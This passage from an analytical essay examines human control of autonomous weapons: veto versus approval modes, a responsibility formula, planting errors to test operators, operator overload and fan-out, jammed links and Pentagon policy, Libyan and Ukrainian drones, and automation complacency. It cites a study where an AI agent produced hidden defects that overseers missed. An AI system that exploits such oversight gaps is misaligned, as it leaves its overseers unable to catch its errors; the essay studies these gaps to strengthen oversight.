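| Goes along with the machine without checking | Presses, and the gun fires at the jet | Stays silent, and the gun fires at the jet |

In veto mode, the jet survives only if the operator is paying attention, has the other screen, works out the answer within nine seconds and has a working button. If any of these conditions isn't met, the gun fires just as it would if the operator had agreed to the shot. In approval mode, most failures keep the gun from firing. It hits the wrong target only if the operator approves the shot, either after misjudging the target or without assessing it.

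This protection would leave the ship undefended if the object were a missile and the operator froze in approval mode, since the missile would reach the ship fifteen seconds after the gun flagged it. That would be a disaster, but it wouldn't make the gun autonomous, because the gun would not have attacked anything. An approval-mode gun might count as effectively autonomous only when its operator keeps approving targets without judging them. This is quite likely in a mass raid, since the crew knows what may happen if nobody approves.

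Sharkey also objects to veto mode on legal grounds. He argues that it undermines presumptions in the laws of war that protect civilians, because the attack goes ahead unless a human intervenes. The objection is stronger for a weapon aimed into a town than for a ship's gun firing at missiles over open sea, where there are fewer civilians and a delay may kill the crew.

In veto mode, an operator's silence is also poor evidence of why they didn't intervene. An operator who studied the target and agreed leaves the same record as one who was asleep. Roff and Moyes propose holding people accountable for inaction, but investigators would first have to find out whether the operator had decided not to intervene.

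### A formula for influence

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, tried to put a number on the operator's contribution. They are engineers at Tel Aviv University, and by "responsibility" they mean causal influence on what happens, leaving guilt and legal liability aside. For a weapon that classifies each object it detects as a target or not, with an operator who then decides whether to engage, their formula is:

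Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Y is the machine's classification of an object, and Z is the outcome, meaning whether the weapon engages that object. H stands for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Entropy is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 bit when two outcomes are equally likely. H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains once somebody knows the machine's classification. The formula therefore gives the share of the uncertainty, from 0 to 1, that the classification does not remove. Douer and Meyer attribute all of this share to the human.

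Suppose the machine classifies 20 of 100 radar contacts as targets, and one operator approves all 20 and engages nothing else. The weapon engages a fifth of the contacts, so H(Z) is about 0.72 bits. But anyone who knew the machine's classifications could predict every engagement, so H(Z | Y) is 0 and the operator's score is 0. The calculation has to include the 80 contacts the machine passed over, because for the 20 nominations alone, the outcome never varies, both entropies are 0, and the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

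At the other limit, the operator's decisions are statistically independent of the machine's. Knowing Y then does not help predict Z, so H(Z | Y) equals H(Z) and the score is 1. Using separate evidence does not guarantee a score of 1. Two competent judges of the same contacts will often agree because both are often right, so a competent operator who never looks at the machine's answer will still score below 1 unless the machine is useless.

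Most operators would fall between these limits. An operator who approves 15 of the 20 nominations, refuses the other five and engages nothing else has an H(Z | Y) of about 0.16 and an H(Z) of about 0.61, which gives a score of about 0.27.

Deciding at random also raises the score under this formula. An operator who tosses a coin for each of the 20 nominations, and so engages ten in the average case, scores about 0.43, higher than the person who refused five for good reasons. An operator who tosses a coin for all 100 contacts scores 1. Douer and Meyer exclude random decisions from their theoretical predictions by assuming a rational operator who knows how good the machine is. A score calculated from people's actual behaviour doesn't include that assumption, so it measures how much the operator influenced the outcome but not how good their judgment was.

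A low score can also mislead. If the operator and the machine both classified every contact perfectly, from entirely separate evidence, the outcome would always match the machine's classification. The operator would then score 0, despite being able to refuse a wrong target if there had been one.

Douer and Meyer contrast their formula with an older one that measures responsibility for a single event by giving each participant a score of 1/(N+1). N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's action made the difference. In approval mode the gun cannot fire without a press, so N is 0 and even a person who presses without looking scores 1 for that shot. A navy can therefore truthfully say that no shot happened without a human, even if the human had no influence on which targets the gun hit.

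The model rates the human and the machine by detection sensitivity, which is how well each can tell targets from other objects. If the machine's sensitivity is more than double the operator's, even a perfectly rational operator should mostly defer to it, and the predicted score is below 20%. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". They also find that approval and veto modes can give the same score, but only because the model leaves out time. In the jet example, the operator who needed twelve seconds would have had more influence in approval mode.

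### What people did in the laboratory

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on 60 students who played quality inspectors in a factory. On each trial, the student saw a rectangle and decided whether it came from a batch of short, sound items or a batch of longer, defective ones. The two batches overlapped in length, so students could not be certain. A red or green light showed how an automatic system had classified the item.

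Half the students had an easier task because their batches overlapped less. Every student did 100 trials with a weak system and 100 with a strong one. The researchers compared the influence they measured with the influence a rational person would have had.

| Student's own ability | System's ability | Predicted influence | Measured influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
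| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were fairly close except when weak students had a strong system. These students overrated their own eyesight and overruled the light too often. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangle and following the light every time, so their extra influence made the decisions worse.

In a second experiment, 30 more students had the weak ability and used a strong system, whose level of caution varied. One version was set to the same priorities as the students. The other was set so strongly against missing defects that it showed red for 65% of sound items. The students' measured influence was 43% with the first version and 85% with the second, compared with predictions of 12% and 73%. They relied less on the system when its priorities differed from theirs, which is rational under the model.

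After using each system, the students also rated how much they had contributed. Across the six combinations of student and system in the two experiments, average felt responsibility closely followed average measured influence, with a correlation of 0.94. But this correlation is based on only six averages, and it does not show that each student knew their own contribution. Their ratings depended most on how good they thought the system was.

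Unlike an overwhelmed gun crew, these students had 30 seconds to look at each rectangle for themselves, and a message after every trial showed whether they had been right. The experiments show how people share decisions with a machine when they have time and their own evidence. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes (2019)*, another paper on the model, describes its analysis as an initial step towards measuring responsibility in real life.

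### Planting errors

Testing whether an operator has control requires observing what the operator does when the machine is wrong. An operator who approves 98 prompts out of 100 may be paying little attention, or may have correctly refused the only two errors. The approval rate alone cannot distinguish these cases, because an attentive operator also approves when the machine is right.

Suppose an instructor runs 200 prompts through a simulator and knows the right answer to each. In 180 of them the machine has correctly identified a missile. In the other 20 the instructor has planted an error, such as an airliner marked as a missile.

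| Operator | Planted errors refused, of 20 | Correct prompts refused, of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Checks each target | 17 (85%) | 4 (2%) |
| Tosses a coin | about 10 (50%) | about 90 (50%) |
| Refuses everything | 20 (100%) | 180 (100%) |

The first operator agrees with all of the machine's correct prompts and the second agrees with 98% of them, a difference that would be easy to miss in a log. The first catches none of the planted errors, while the second catches 17.

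The column of correct prompts is necessary because an operator who refuses everything will catch every error. The important measure is the gap between the refusal rates for wrong and correct prompts, which is 83 percentage points for the operator who checks and zero for the other three, including the coin-tosser who scored well on Douer and Meyer's formula. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, likewise defines appropriate reliance as intervening on wrong outputs while trusting a system that works well.

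The number of errors in a test also matters. An operator who normally catches half of all errors will miss three in a row one time in eight, so a test with three errors proves little. Missing all 20 errors in a longer test is much stronger evidence, because even an operator who normally catches only 14% of errors would miss all 20 just one time in twenty.

Since at least the 1990s, researchers have used the detection of system failures as a measure of trust in automation. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) suggests a similar approach for civilian AI. The people who oversee a high-risk system in Europe would monitor it for a set period, to test whether these people detect wrong outputs and override them correctly.

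Asking operators how well they are doing is a poor substitute for measuring their performance. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced work with hidden defects. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the defects. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed them, and others found evidence of them but misread it. Douer and Meyer's students judged themselves more accurately on average, but they were rating how much they had contributed, and they were told after each trial whether they were right, which gun crews rarely learn so quickly.

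Errors planted to test a crew need to resemble those the machine is likely to make, because everyone will catch an obvious one, such as a supposed missile moving at walking pace. Nobody can safely plant errors in a loaded weapon during a real raid, and people may check more carefully in a simulator when they know they are being tested. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgment in science, compares results under neutral instructions with results under explicit instructions to audit. An instructor could do the same with a gun crew, and a large gap would suggest that the crew can catch errors but ordinarily doesn't.

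A low catch rate can have several causes. The operator who let the airliner through may have lacked a second radar, the time to check it or permission to refuse. The instructor can find the cause by changing one condition at a time, for example by running the same prompts once a minute and then once every two seconds. If the operator catches 17 errors at the slow pace and two at the fast one, the training, radar and button are probably adequate and the problem is a lack of time.

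## When the operator has no chance to act

An attentive, well-trained operator who is suspicious of the machine can still have no influence on most of what it attacks if there are too many targets to check or the operator's commands never reach the weapon. These failures are easier to establish than inattention or over-trust because they depend on counts, times and radio signals.

### Four targets a minute

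Suppose that software finds four targets a minute and one operator needs a minute to check each. In an hour, the software finds 240 targets and the operator checks at most 60 of them, a quarter. If the software is wrong about one target in twenty, 12 of the 240 are ambulances, friendly vehicles or other mistaken targets. If these errors are spread evenly through the hour, an operator who recognizes every error among the targets checked would catch three of the 12.

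In veto mode, the weapon attacks the other 180 targets although nobody has looked at them, and nine of those are mistakes. It also attacks the 57 that the operator checked and let through.

In approval mode the weapon waits for the crew's approval, and the 180 unchecked targets form a queue that grows by three a minute. A target that joins the queue at the end of the hour will wait three hours, and by then anything that can move has probably gone. No unchecked target gets hit, but the crew loses three quarters of its attacks, and a crew under fire may not survive that. The obvious way to avoid losing those attacks is to approve targets faster than anyone can check them, which has the same result as veto mode.

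In general, the share of targets that operators can check is at most n / (r × t), where n is the number of operators, r the number of targets arriving per minute and t the minutes that each check takes. If the result is above 1, the operators have time to spare. At four targets a minute:

| Time per check | Operators | Share checked, at most | Unchecked per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1 | 12.5% | 210 |
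| 1 minute | 1 | 25% | 180 |
| 1 minute | 2 | 50% | 120 |
| 30 seconds | 1 | 50% | 120 |
| 15 seconds | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 1 minute | 4 | 100% | 0 |

A fifteen-second check is likely to be worse than a longer one, but if it catches half of the errors, an operator who gives every target fifteen seconds will stop six of the 12 mistakes, twice as many as one who examines a quarter of the targets perfectly. The operator could also spend the hour on the 60 targets about which the software is least confident. That works well if the software's mistakes get low confidence scores, but badly if the enemy has built decoys that get high ones. One decision can also cover several targets. An officer who picks a particular formation of ten tanks has selected all ten, perhaps in the time it takes to select one.

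The table is too kind in one respect, because it assumes that a target arrives every fifteen seconds exactly. If targets arrive at random, at an average of four a minute, then more than four arrive in over a third of all minutes. Suppose the weapon attacks one minute after finding a target, so that a one-minute check has to start at once, and any target that finds every operator busy goes unchecked. The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang solved this problem a century ago for telephone calls that find every line engaged. With a = r × t, which is 4 here, the share that goes unchecked is:

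(aⁿ / n!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ/n!)

One operator misses 80% of the targets, somewhat more than the 75% in the table. Four operators, who would be just enough if targets arrived at regular intervals, miss 31%. It takes ten operators to miss less than 1%, and on average six of them would have nothing to do, so an army that is short of people will not staff the post that way.

Extra operators do not help when a single check takes longer than the weapon waits before firing. If a gun fires after nine seconds and a check takes twelve, a hundred operators with one target each would all finish three seconds too late.

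An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, argues that human reviewers defeat much of the machine's purpose if they redo its work, but lose much of their own purpose if they don't. The first half of this dilemma is overstated, because checking a target can take much less time than finding it. For example, an analyst may need only a minute to judge an image that software found by searching a thousand hours of video. The dilemma does hold once the machine finds targets faster than people can check the images.

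Armed forces can also respond by openly changing the human role. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April. In the new version, the military expects a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Monitoring also takes time, so one person in the example still could not check more than a quarter of the targets, but the AI could initiate action against the rest without a human check.

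### How many drones one person can control

Robotics researchers have a formula for a closely related problem, which is how many vehicles one person can usefully run. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called this number "fan-out" and derived it from two quantities. Neglect tolerance, NT, is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction effort, IE, is roughly the time that the operator has to spend on the robot to set it going again. Each robot takes up a share IE / (IE + NT) of the operator's time, and fan-out is the inverse of that share:

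FO = (IE + NT) / IE

Suppose a drone can search for nine minutes before it needs a decision, and each decision takes the operator one minute. Each drone then takes a tenth of the operator's time, so the fan-out, the number of drones one operator can handle, is (1 + 9) / 1, or ten.

Olsen and Goodrich acknowledged the formula's limits. Neglect tolerance and interaction effort are not independent, since a robot that takes orders in formal logic might work alone for hours but take even longer to instruct. A designer can raise neglect tolerance just by making the robot slower. Interaction effort also tends to rise as robots are added, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing. In *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) objected that the formula assumes ideal conditions, in which the operator moves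 from one robot to the next in sequence and no false alarms occur.

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, and her colleagues corrected the formula for waiting time, WT, which is how long a vehicle needs attention before it gets any:

FO = NT / (IE + WT) + 1

With no waiting, this formula is the same as the original. A vehicle waits because the operator is busy with another one, needs a moment to recall what the waiting vehicle was doing, or has not noticed that it needs help. If each drone in the example waits two minutes on average, the fan-out falls from ten to 9 / 3 + 1, or four. In simulations that Cummings and Paul Mitchell published in 2008, waiting reduced the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, and the largest cause was operators not noticing that a drone needed help. The reduction was still 36% in a highly automated system that ran in veto mode.

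For weapons, both versions have a flaw that matters more than waiting, which is that they can count a drone as effective when nobody is supervising it. They estimate how many vehicles one person can keep effective, and Olsen and Goodrich suggested measuring effectiveness in an assault by targets destroyed and losses taken. By that measure, a drone in approval mode does badly while it circles and waits for an answer. A drone in veto mode keeps destroying targets with nobody watching, so its neglect tolerance and fan-out are both very high. A claim that one soldier can control fifty armed drones may therefore mean only that the drones can keep attacking with little input from the soldier.

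The formula is more informative if "interaction" means checking a target and every target must be checked. Ten drones that each need a one-minute decision every ten minutes require one decision a minute, which takes up all of the operator's time. Fan-out is then the number of drones that fully occupies the operator, and a prudent commander would stay well below it.

### Experiments with several vehicles

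Researchers can measure fan-out by adding robots until the team's performance stops improving, though this takes many trials. They can also give one person more robots than they can handle and count how many are working effectively at any moment. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measured the number of robots and how long each stayed active, then solved the equation for interaction effort, which is hard to observe because so much of it is thinking.

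Another method is to see what else the operator can do at the same time. Olsen and Goodrich describe an experiment in which Jacob Crandall had people do mental arithmetic while driving a robot by remote control. With a more autonomous control scheme, people solved many more problems and drove slightly better, although Crandall tested very few people. This is good evidence that automation frees attention, but Crandall did not ask anyone to spot the robot's mistakes.

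In a 2007 study closer to the military case, Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to urgent new targets. Performance and awareness of the situation were significantly worse with 16 missiles. The researchers suggested that performance declines sharply once operators are busy more than about 70% of the time. If that holds for the ten drones above, the operator should have seven at most, even before allowing for waiting.

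One person can supervise a large swarm of robots, but checking targets one by one is a different task. In 2023, Julie Adams of Oregon State University and colleagues reported on field exercises for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one commander supervised more than 100 flying and wheeled robots. The commander's estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time. The commander was choosing manoeuvres for whole groups of robots, which Adams compared to a quarterback calling plays. Someone checking a hundred separate targets would still need time for each one, even with better swarm software.

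### When the link breaks

A crew flying a drone by radio needs to send it commands and receive video back. A jammer blocks these signals by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so a jammer near the target has an advantage. If the operator is ten kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is one kilometre away, the noise reaches the drone 100 times more strongly than the commands. The drone also descends as it attacks, so hills and buildings may come between it and its crew. Links therefore tend to fail in the last part of the flight, when the operator would be deciding whether to go through with the attack.

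Losing either signal ends the operator's control. The operator cannot judge the target without video, and if the command link fails, the operator can watch a mistake happen but not stop it. The designer has to decide in advance what the drone will do when a signal is lost.

| Response to a lost link | Who chose the target it hits | What the operator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Abort, by disarming or crashing harmlessly | It hits no target | The attack and usually the drone |
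| Return, or circle until contact resumes | It hits no target | Time |
| Continue to the target already chosen | The operator, before the break | The chance to call it off |
| Search for a new target | The drone | The choice of target |

Only the last clearly takes target selection away from people. The first two are safer for bystanders, but they let an enemy defeat every attack with a jammer, so designers have a strong reason to prefer the others.

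A drone that loses its link and continues to the chosen target is a borderline case. If the target is a bridge and the link fails two seconds before impact, the operator has already made every decision that mattered. The crew of a German Wren torpedo could not call it back either, and Scharre and Horowitz still counted a human in the loop. If the target is a truck, however, the software has to keep recognising that truck in a changing picture. Smoke may hide it for a moment, and when the smoke clears the tracker may settle on a similar truck, so that the drone hits one the operator did not choose.

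Tan describes a longer gap. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Tan thinks this would arguably break the chain of human judgment, and that seems right, since the drones would have to determine which tanks had been part of it. The operator's choice determines less of what the drones attack as the scene changes, and there is no fixed number of minutes after which it stops applying.

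Losing the communications link has the same effect as an operator who does nothing. A gun in approval mode holds fire, and a gun in veto mode keeps firing. If somebody jams the link to a distant supervisor, a supervised autonomous weapon therefore becomes unsupervised without anyone changing its mode, unless its designers have made it hold fire whenever it loses contact.

### The Pentagon's rule on lost communications

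The 2012 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to plan for "degraded or lost communications". In that event, the weapon could continue to a previously selected target, but it was not to search for new targets or select and engage them. The department no longer has this explicit rule, but an old copy of the directive remains on its website, so the rule is easy to mistake for current policy.

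The January 2023 version does not include the sentence. The U.S. Department of Defense now has a more general requirement that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons complete engagements within a time, an area and other limits consistent with what commanders and operators intended. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before it continues. A drone that has lost its link cannot obtain input, so it must stop if it is about to exceed those limits. If it can finish within them, the requirement does not prevent it from continuing alone.

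The old prohibition survives indirectly, through the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. A drone built to look for new targets when it loses contact with its operator does not meet that definition, however rarely that happens. The department exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system", and a search that starts when the link fails appears to be such a mode. The new text puts a weapon with this feature in a different class instead of forbidding the feature in semi-autonomous weapons, and senior officials may then approve the weapon.

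The glossary lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures. But the department defines minimising as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. A commander could therefore argue that a weapon that aborts its attack whenever the enemy jams it doesn't meet those objectives.

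Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original text, reviewed the new one in detail in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. He did not mention the missing sentence, but he commented only on the changes he found most significant. He noted that the limit on area was new, and concluded that the department cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on time and area. A jammed drone that officials have approved as an autonomous weapon may therefore search, but only within the limits someone has set.

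He also pointed out a change that makes links more important. Under the 2012 text, a supervised autonomous weapon was exempt from the special approval only if people were located with it, so that they could, for example, shut it down by hand. The 2023 text drops this condition and also allows such weapons to defend uncrewed vessels without special approval. The supervisor of a gun on a crewless ship cannot shut it down by hand, and the Directive has no specific rule that the gun must hold fire when the link fails.

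Human Rights Watch objected to a different deletion. The 2012 text aimed to minimise failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", and the department removed those words. An official explained that people had asked what "control" meant and how it differed from "judgment". The practical effect may be small, because designers still have to protect weapons against interference by unauthorised parties. But it is reasonable to ask who or what is in control when communications fail, and the word "control" was useful for asking that.

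### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that a drone has attacked people without a link to its operator comes from a UN report of March 2021. A panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya described fighting in 2020 in which forces loyal to the Tripoli government drove back those of Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish quadcopter with an explosive charge, had hunted down convoys and retreating troops. It added that these weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data connection to the operator, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

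If that description is accurate, it fits the fourth response in the table. The word "find" implies that the drone, not its operator, was to locate the target. The panel described how the weapons were programmed, but it did not identify any particular attack that a Kargu-2 had made in that mode. Its sentence about the hunted convoys also covers ordinary remotely piloted aircraft, so a reader cannot tell which weapon hit what. The panel also did not report that an autonomous attack had killed anyone, although many headlines implied that one had.

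The manufacturer, STM, disputes the claim. According to Tan, the company states that a human operator is meant to perform the Kargu-2's precision strikes in full. That describes the operator's intended role, but it doesn't establish what a militia in Libya did with the settings it had. The panel established that the weapon was there and alleged that it could attack without a data link to its operator. Whether it ever did so is unknown. Wreckage alone could not settle the question, because a drone leaves much the same debris whether an operator steered it into a truck or it found the truck by itself.

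### Ukraine in 2025 and 2026

Jamming is routine in Ukraine, and the usual countermeasure is terminal guidance. The pilot flies the drone towards the target and marks it on the screen, and software steers the last stretch even if the link fails. Full autonomy remains rare in the war, according to another opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, from 2026. Most systems still have an operator in or on the loop, and use autonomy to home in on a target, navigate through jamming or avoid collisions.

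Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, cites press reports that seem to go further. In these reports, Ukrainian forces use loitering munitions, drones that circle before diving onto a target, that can strike without human approval in the last stage of flight. The two accounts are compatible, because a munition can strike without final approval and still be striking the target its pilot marked a few seconds before. The reports therefore do not by themselves show that drones are choosing targets.

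Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, is harder to classify. Tan writes that operators selected the final target groups by hand on their screens. The drones could adjust their path after losing the signal, identify and prioritise targets with on-board vision, and detonate on impact. Selecting a row of bombers counts as selecting a specific target group, so the raid probably fits the American definition of semi-autonomous, even if software chose which bomber to hit. Leaving that choice to software does little harm on a military airfield, where everything in the row is a bomber, but it could be disastrous on a road with mixed traffic. The strike on the Zaporizhzhia gas station in July 2026 shows how hard it is to reconstruct such a choice afterwards.

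The clearest candidate for the fourth response is the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025 and that Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous. Its sensors and software let it operate where radio control is impossible, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. This evidence comes from Russia's enemy and concerns what the drone can do. If it is right, the V2U is an autonomous weapon by design, and we don't need a notion of effective autonomy to explain it.

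Reports from Ukraine describe another kind of strain, a shortage of operators. According to The Cipher Brief, one brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week, and front-line units have 50% to 60% of their authorised strength. Ukraine allocated $2.8 billion in 2025 to buy millions of attack drones, some of which cost as little as $400. A pilot usually steers one such drone at a time and watches it closely, but drones are now easier to replace than pilots. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that Ukraine needs to remove drone operators from the battlefield. The ultimate aim is full autonomy. The first step is to let operators fly drones from anywhere in the country, which protects them but makes them more dependent on a communications link.

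Ukraine has already accepted that people are too slow to approve each interception in air defence. Its Octopus interceptor drone is designed to find and destroy incoming Russian drones without that approval. The Cipher Brief argues that insisting on approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than it prevents, which is plausible when the targets are attack drones. Octopus is openly a supervised autonomous weapon, with no claim that a person judges each shot.

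There is more risk of human control becoming a pretence with Avengers, a Ukrainian platform that analyses video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. It does not fire weapons. People validate the targets and decide which to use scarce ammunition on, and officials describe the platform as a filter for human judgment. One question in the essay is at what point exhausted analysts will rubber-stamp what the software finds.

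Nobody can tell from the weekly total whether Ukraine's analysts are too overloaded to check the targets or have the time and approve them anyway. Twelve thousand a week is one every 50 seconds, day and night, which would overwhelm a single analyst. But ten minutes on each would take 2,000 hours, or 50 people working 40 hours a week, and an army of Ukraine's size could find 50 people. Whether analysts have enough time depends on how the work is spread. A command post that receives a hundred detections in the first hour of an assault may have three tired analysts on duty, while another post has almost nothing to check. Answering the question would also require figures for how long analysts spend on each target and how many they reject, which the essay doesn't give.

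## When the operator could act but does not

An analyst with ten minutes for each target can still approve every target that the software proposes. A gun operator with enough time, a second radar and a working button can do the same. Psychologists have studied three reasons why people fail to stop a machine's mistakes. Their attention fades during a long watch in which little happens. They stop checking a machine that is usually right, which psychologists call complacency. Or they accept the machine's output despite evidence against it, which is called automation bias.

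All three can leave the same record, a wrong target that nobody stopped, but they have different causes and remedies.

| Mechanism | What the operator does | What makes it worse | What can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading attention | Misses a rare signal late in a watch | Long watches with few events | Breaks, shorter watches, feedback |
| Complacency | Stops checking the machine and attends to other work | Steady reliability, competing tasks | Fewer tasks, experience of the machine failing |
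| Automation bias | Accepts a wrong output despite contrary evidence | High trust in the machine | Training about the bias, feedback, rewards for accuracy |

An instructor can partly distinguish fading attention, complacency and automation bias by planting errors in a simulator. If the operator catches fewer errors as the hours pass, even with nothing else to do, attention is probably fading. If the operator catches fewer errors only when there is other work to do and the machine has been right for a long time, complacency is more likely. An operator who accepts a wrong target in the first minute, despite contrary evidence on the screen, is probably showing automation bias.

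### Attention on a long watch

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why radar operators missed signals. He published his findings in 1948. In his "clock test", a person spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps. The pointer occasionally jumped two steps at once, which was easy to see, and the person had to report it.

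Detection accuracy fell by about 10% within the first half hour and then declined more slowly. People also took longer to respond. Mackworth found that shorter watches, breaks and feedback all improved performance, and that amphetamines also improved it for a while.

Neither trust in a machine nor overload can explain the decline, because the participants in this experiment had no machine to rely on and were not overloaded. The decline was also fairly modest. People still detected most of the jumps, so a tired watchkeeper remains a safeguard, though a worse one than a fresh watchkeeper. The slower response may matter more for weapons. The gun operator who had nine seconds to recognise a friendly jet, and needed six, would have been too late if delayed by more than three seconds.

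### A machine that is usually right

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh provided the first experimental evidence of complacency in 1993. Their volunteers used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer, keeping an aircraft on course and managing its fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions. The volunteers were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others.

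After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability varied. The variation apparently kept people checking. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and varying the reliability made no difference. Boredom therefore can't explain the result, because the people with the least to do performed well. Complacency looks more like a choice, perhaps an unconscious one, to direct attention where it seems to be needed.

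An operator's choice not to check the computer is sometimes sensible. Suppose a gun's computer is wrong in one prompt out of 20 and its operator catches 85% of the errors. In 1,000 prompts the computer makes 50 errors, and seven or eight get through. The navy then installs a computer that is wrong once in 1,000 prompts, and the operator stops checking, so one error gets through. The gun is much safer, but the operator, who used to stop 42 or 43 wrong shots, no longer stops any. A fall in accidents is therefore not evidence that the operator still has control.

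### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the wider problem in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 essay about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job partly because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they don't know how to automate. They also ask people to watch the machine in case it fails, which is the kind of monitoring Mackworth had shown people do badly.

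Automation also takes away operators' practice. They learn how a process behaves by controlling it by hand every day, and they gradually lose that skill when they watch a machine control it instead. The machine hands control back to them when something unusual has happened, which is when the job is hardest. Bainbridge argued that a better machine makes this worse, because its operator gets less practice. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

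If the improved gun flags ten targets a month and is wrong once in 1,000, an operator will see a wrong target about once every eight years, and many operators would leave the post without ever seeing one.

Training can make up for some of this. Airline pilots practise engine failures in simulators because few will ever have one in flight, and a gun crew can similarly practise catching planted errors. Bainbridge's argument implies that even a reliable machine needs an operator who is expensive to train, which is a problem for an armed force that bought the machine to reduce its staffing.

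### The Uber and Tesla crashes

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with a paid safety operator at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. The operator had been looking at a phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the car hit her.

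The operator had time to act, she could see the road, and the brake and steering wheel worked. The Board concluded in 2019 that she had failed to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. It also blamed Uber for overseeing its operators badly and having no adequate way to counter their complacency. Uber had earlier put two people in each car, then removed one. The case fits complacency better than fading attention, because the operator was attending to her phone rather than watching the road and missing a signal.

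Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, relies on ordinary drivers rather than paid ones to watch the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation in 2021 after Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that added stronger warnings for inattentive drivers.

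The regulator closed that investigation in April 2024. It had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. It had enough detail on 109 crashes to estimate when the hazard became visible, and in 59 of them an attentive driver could have seen it at least five seconds before the impact. The regulator judged that Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for what Autopilot allowed them to do. It immediately opened an investigation into whether the recall had fixed the problem, because some cars with the update had also crashed.

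These crashes show that inattentive supervision kills people outside the laboratory. They don't show how common such inattention is, because investigators study crashes and not the cases where a driver notices the hazard and brakes. The problem isn't confined to Tesla. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), an opinion piece in Stanford's student newspaper, cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety test in which only one of 14 partly automated driving systems earned an acceptable rating for its safeguards. It also mentions research showing that drivers who take back control need some time to readapt before they steer safely. A driver who looks up five seconds before a crash therefore has less than five seconds in which to steer safely.

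### Missed events and false prompts

Drivers who look away miss the evidence that the machine is wrong. Automation bias also includes cases where people follow the machine's advice even when they could check it at a glance.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on this in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes what seems to be the same experiment in detail. Eighty students flew eight short flights on a simple simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right.

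The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events that needed a response. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. These misses are errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine does not alert them, and they overlap with complacency.

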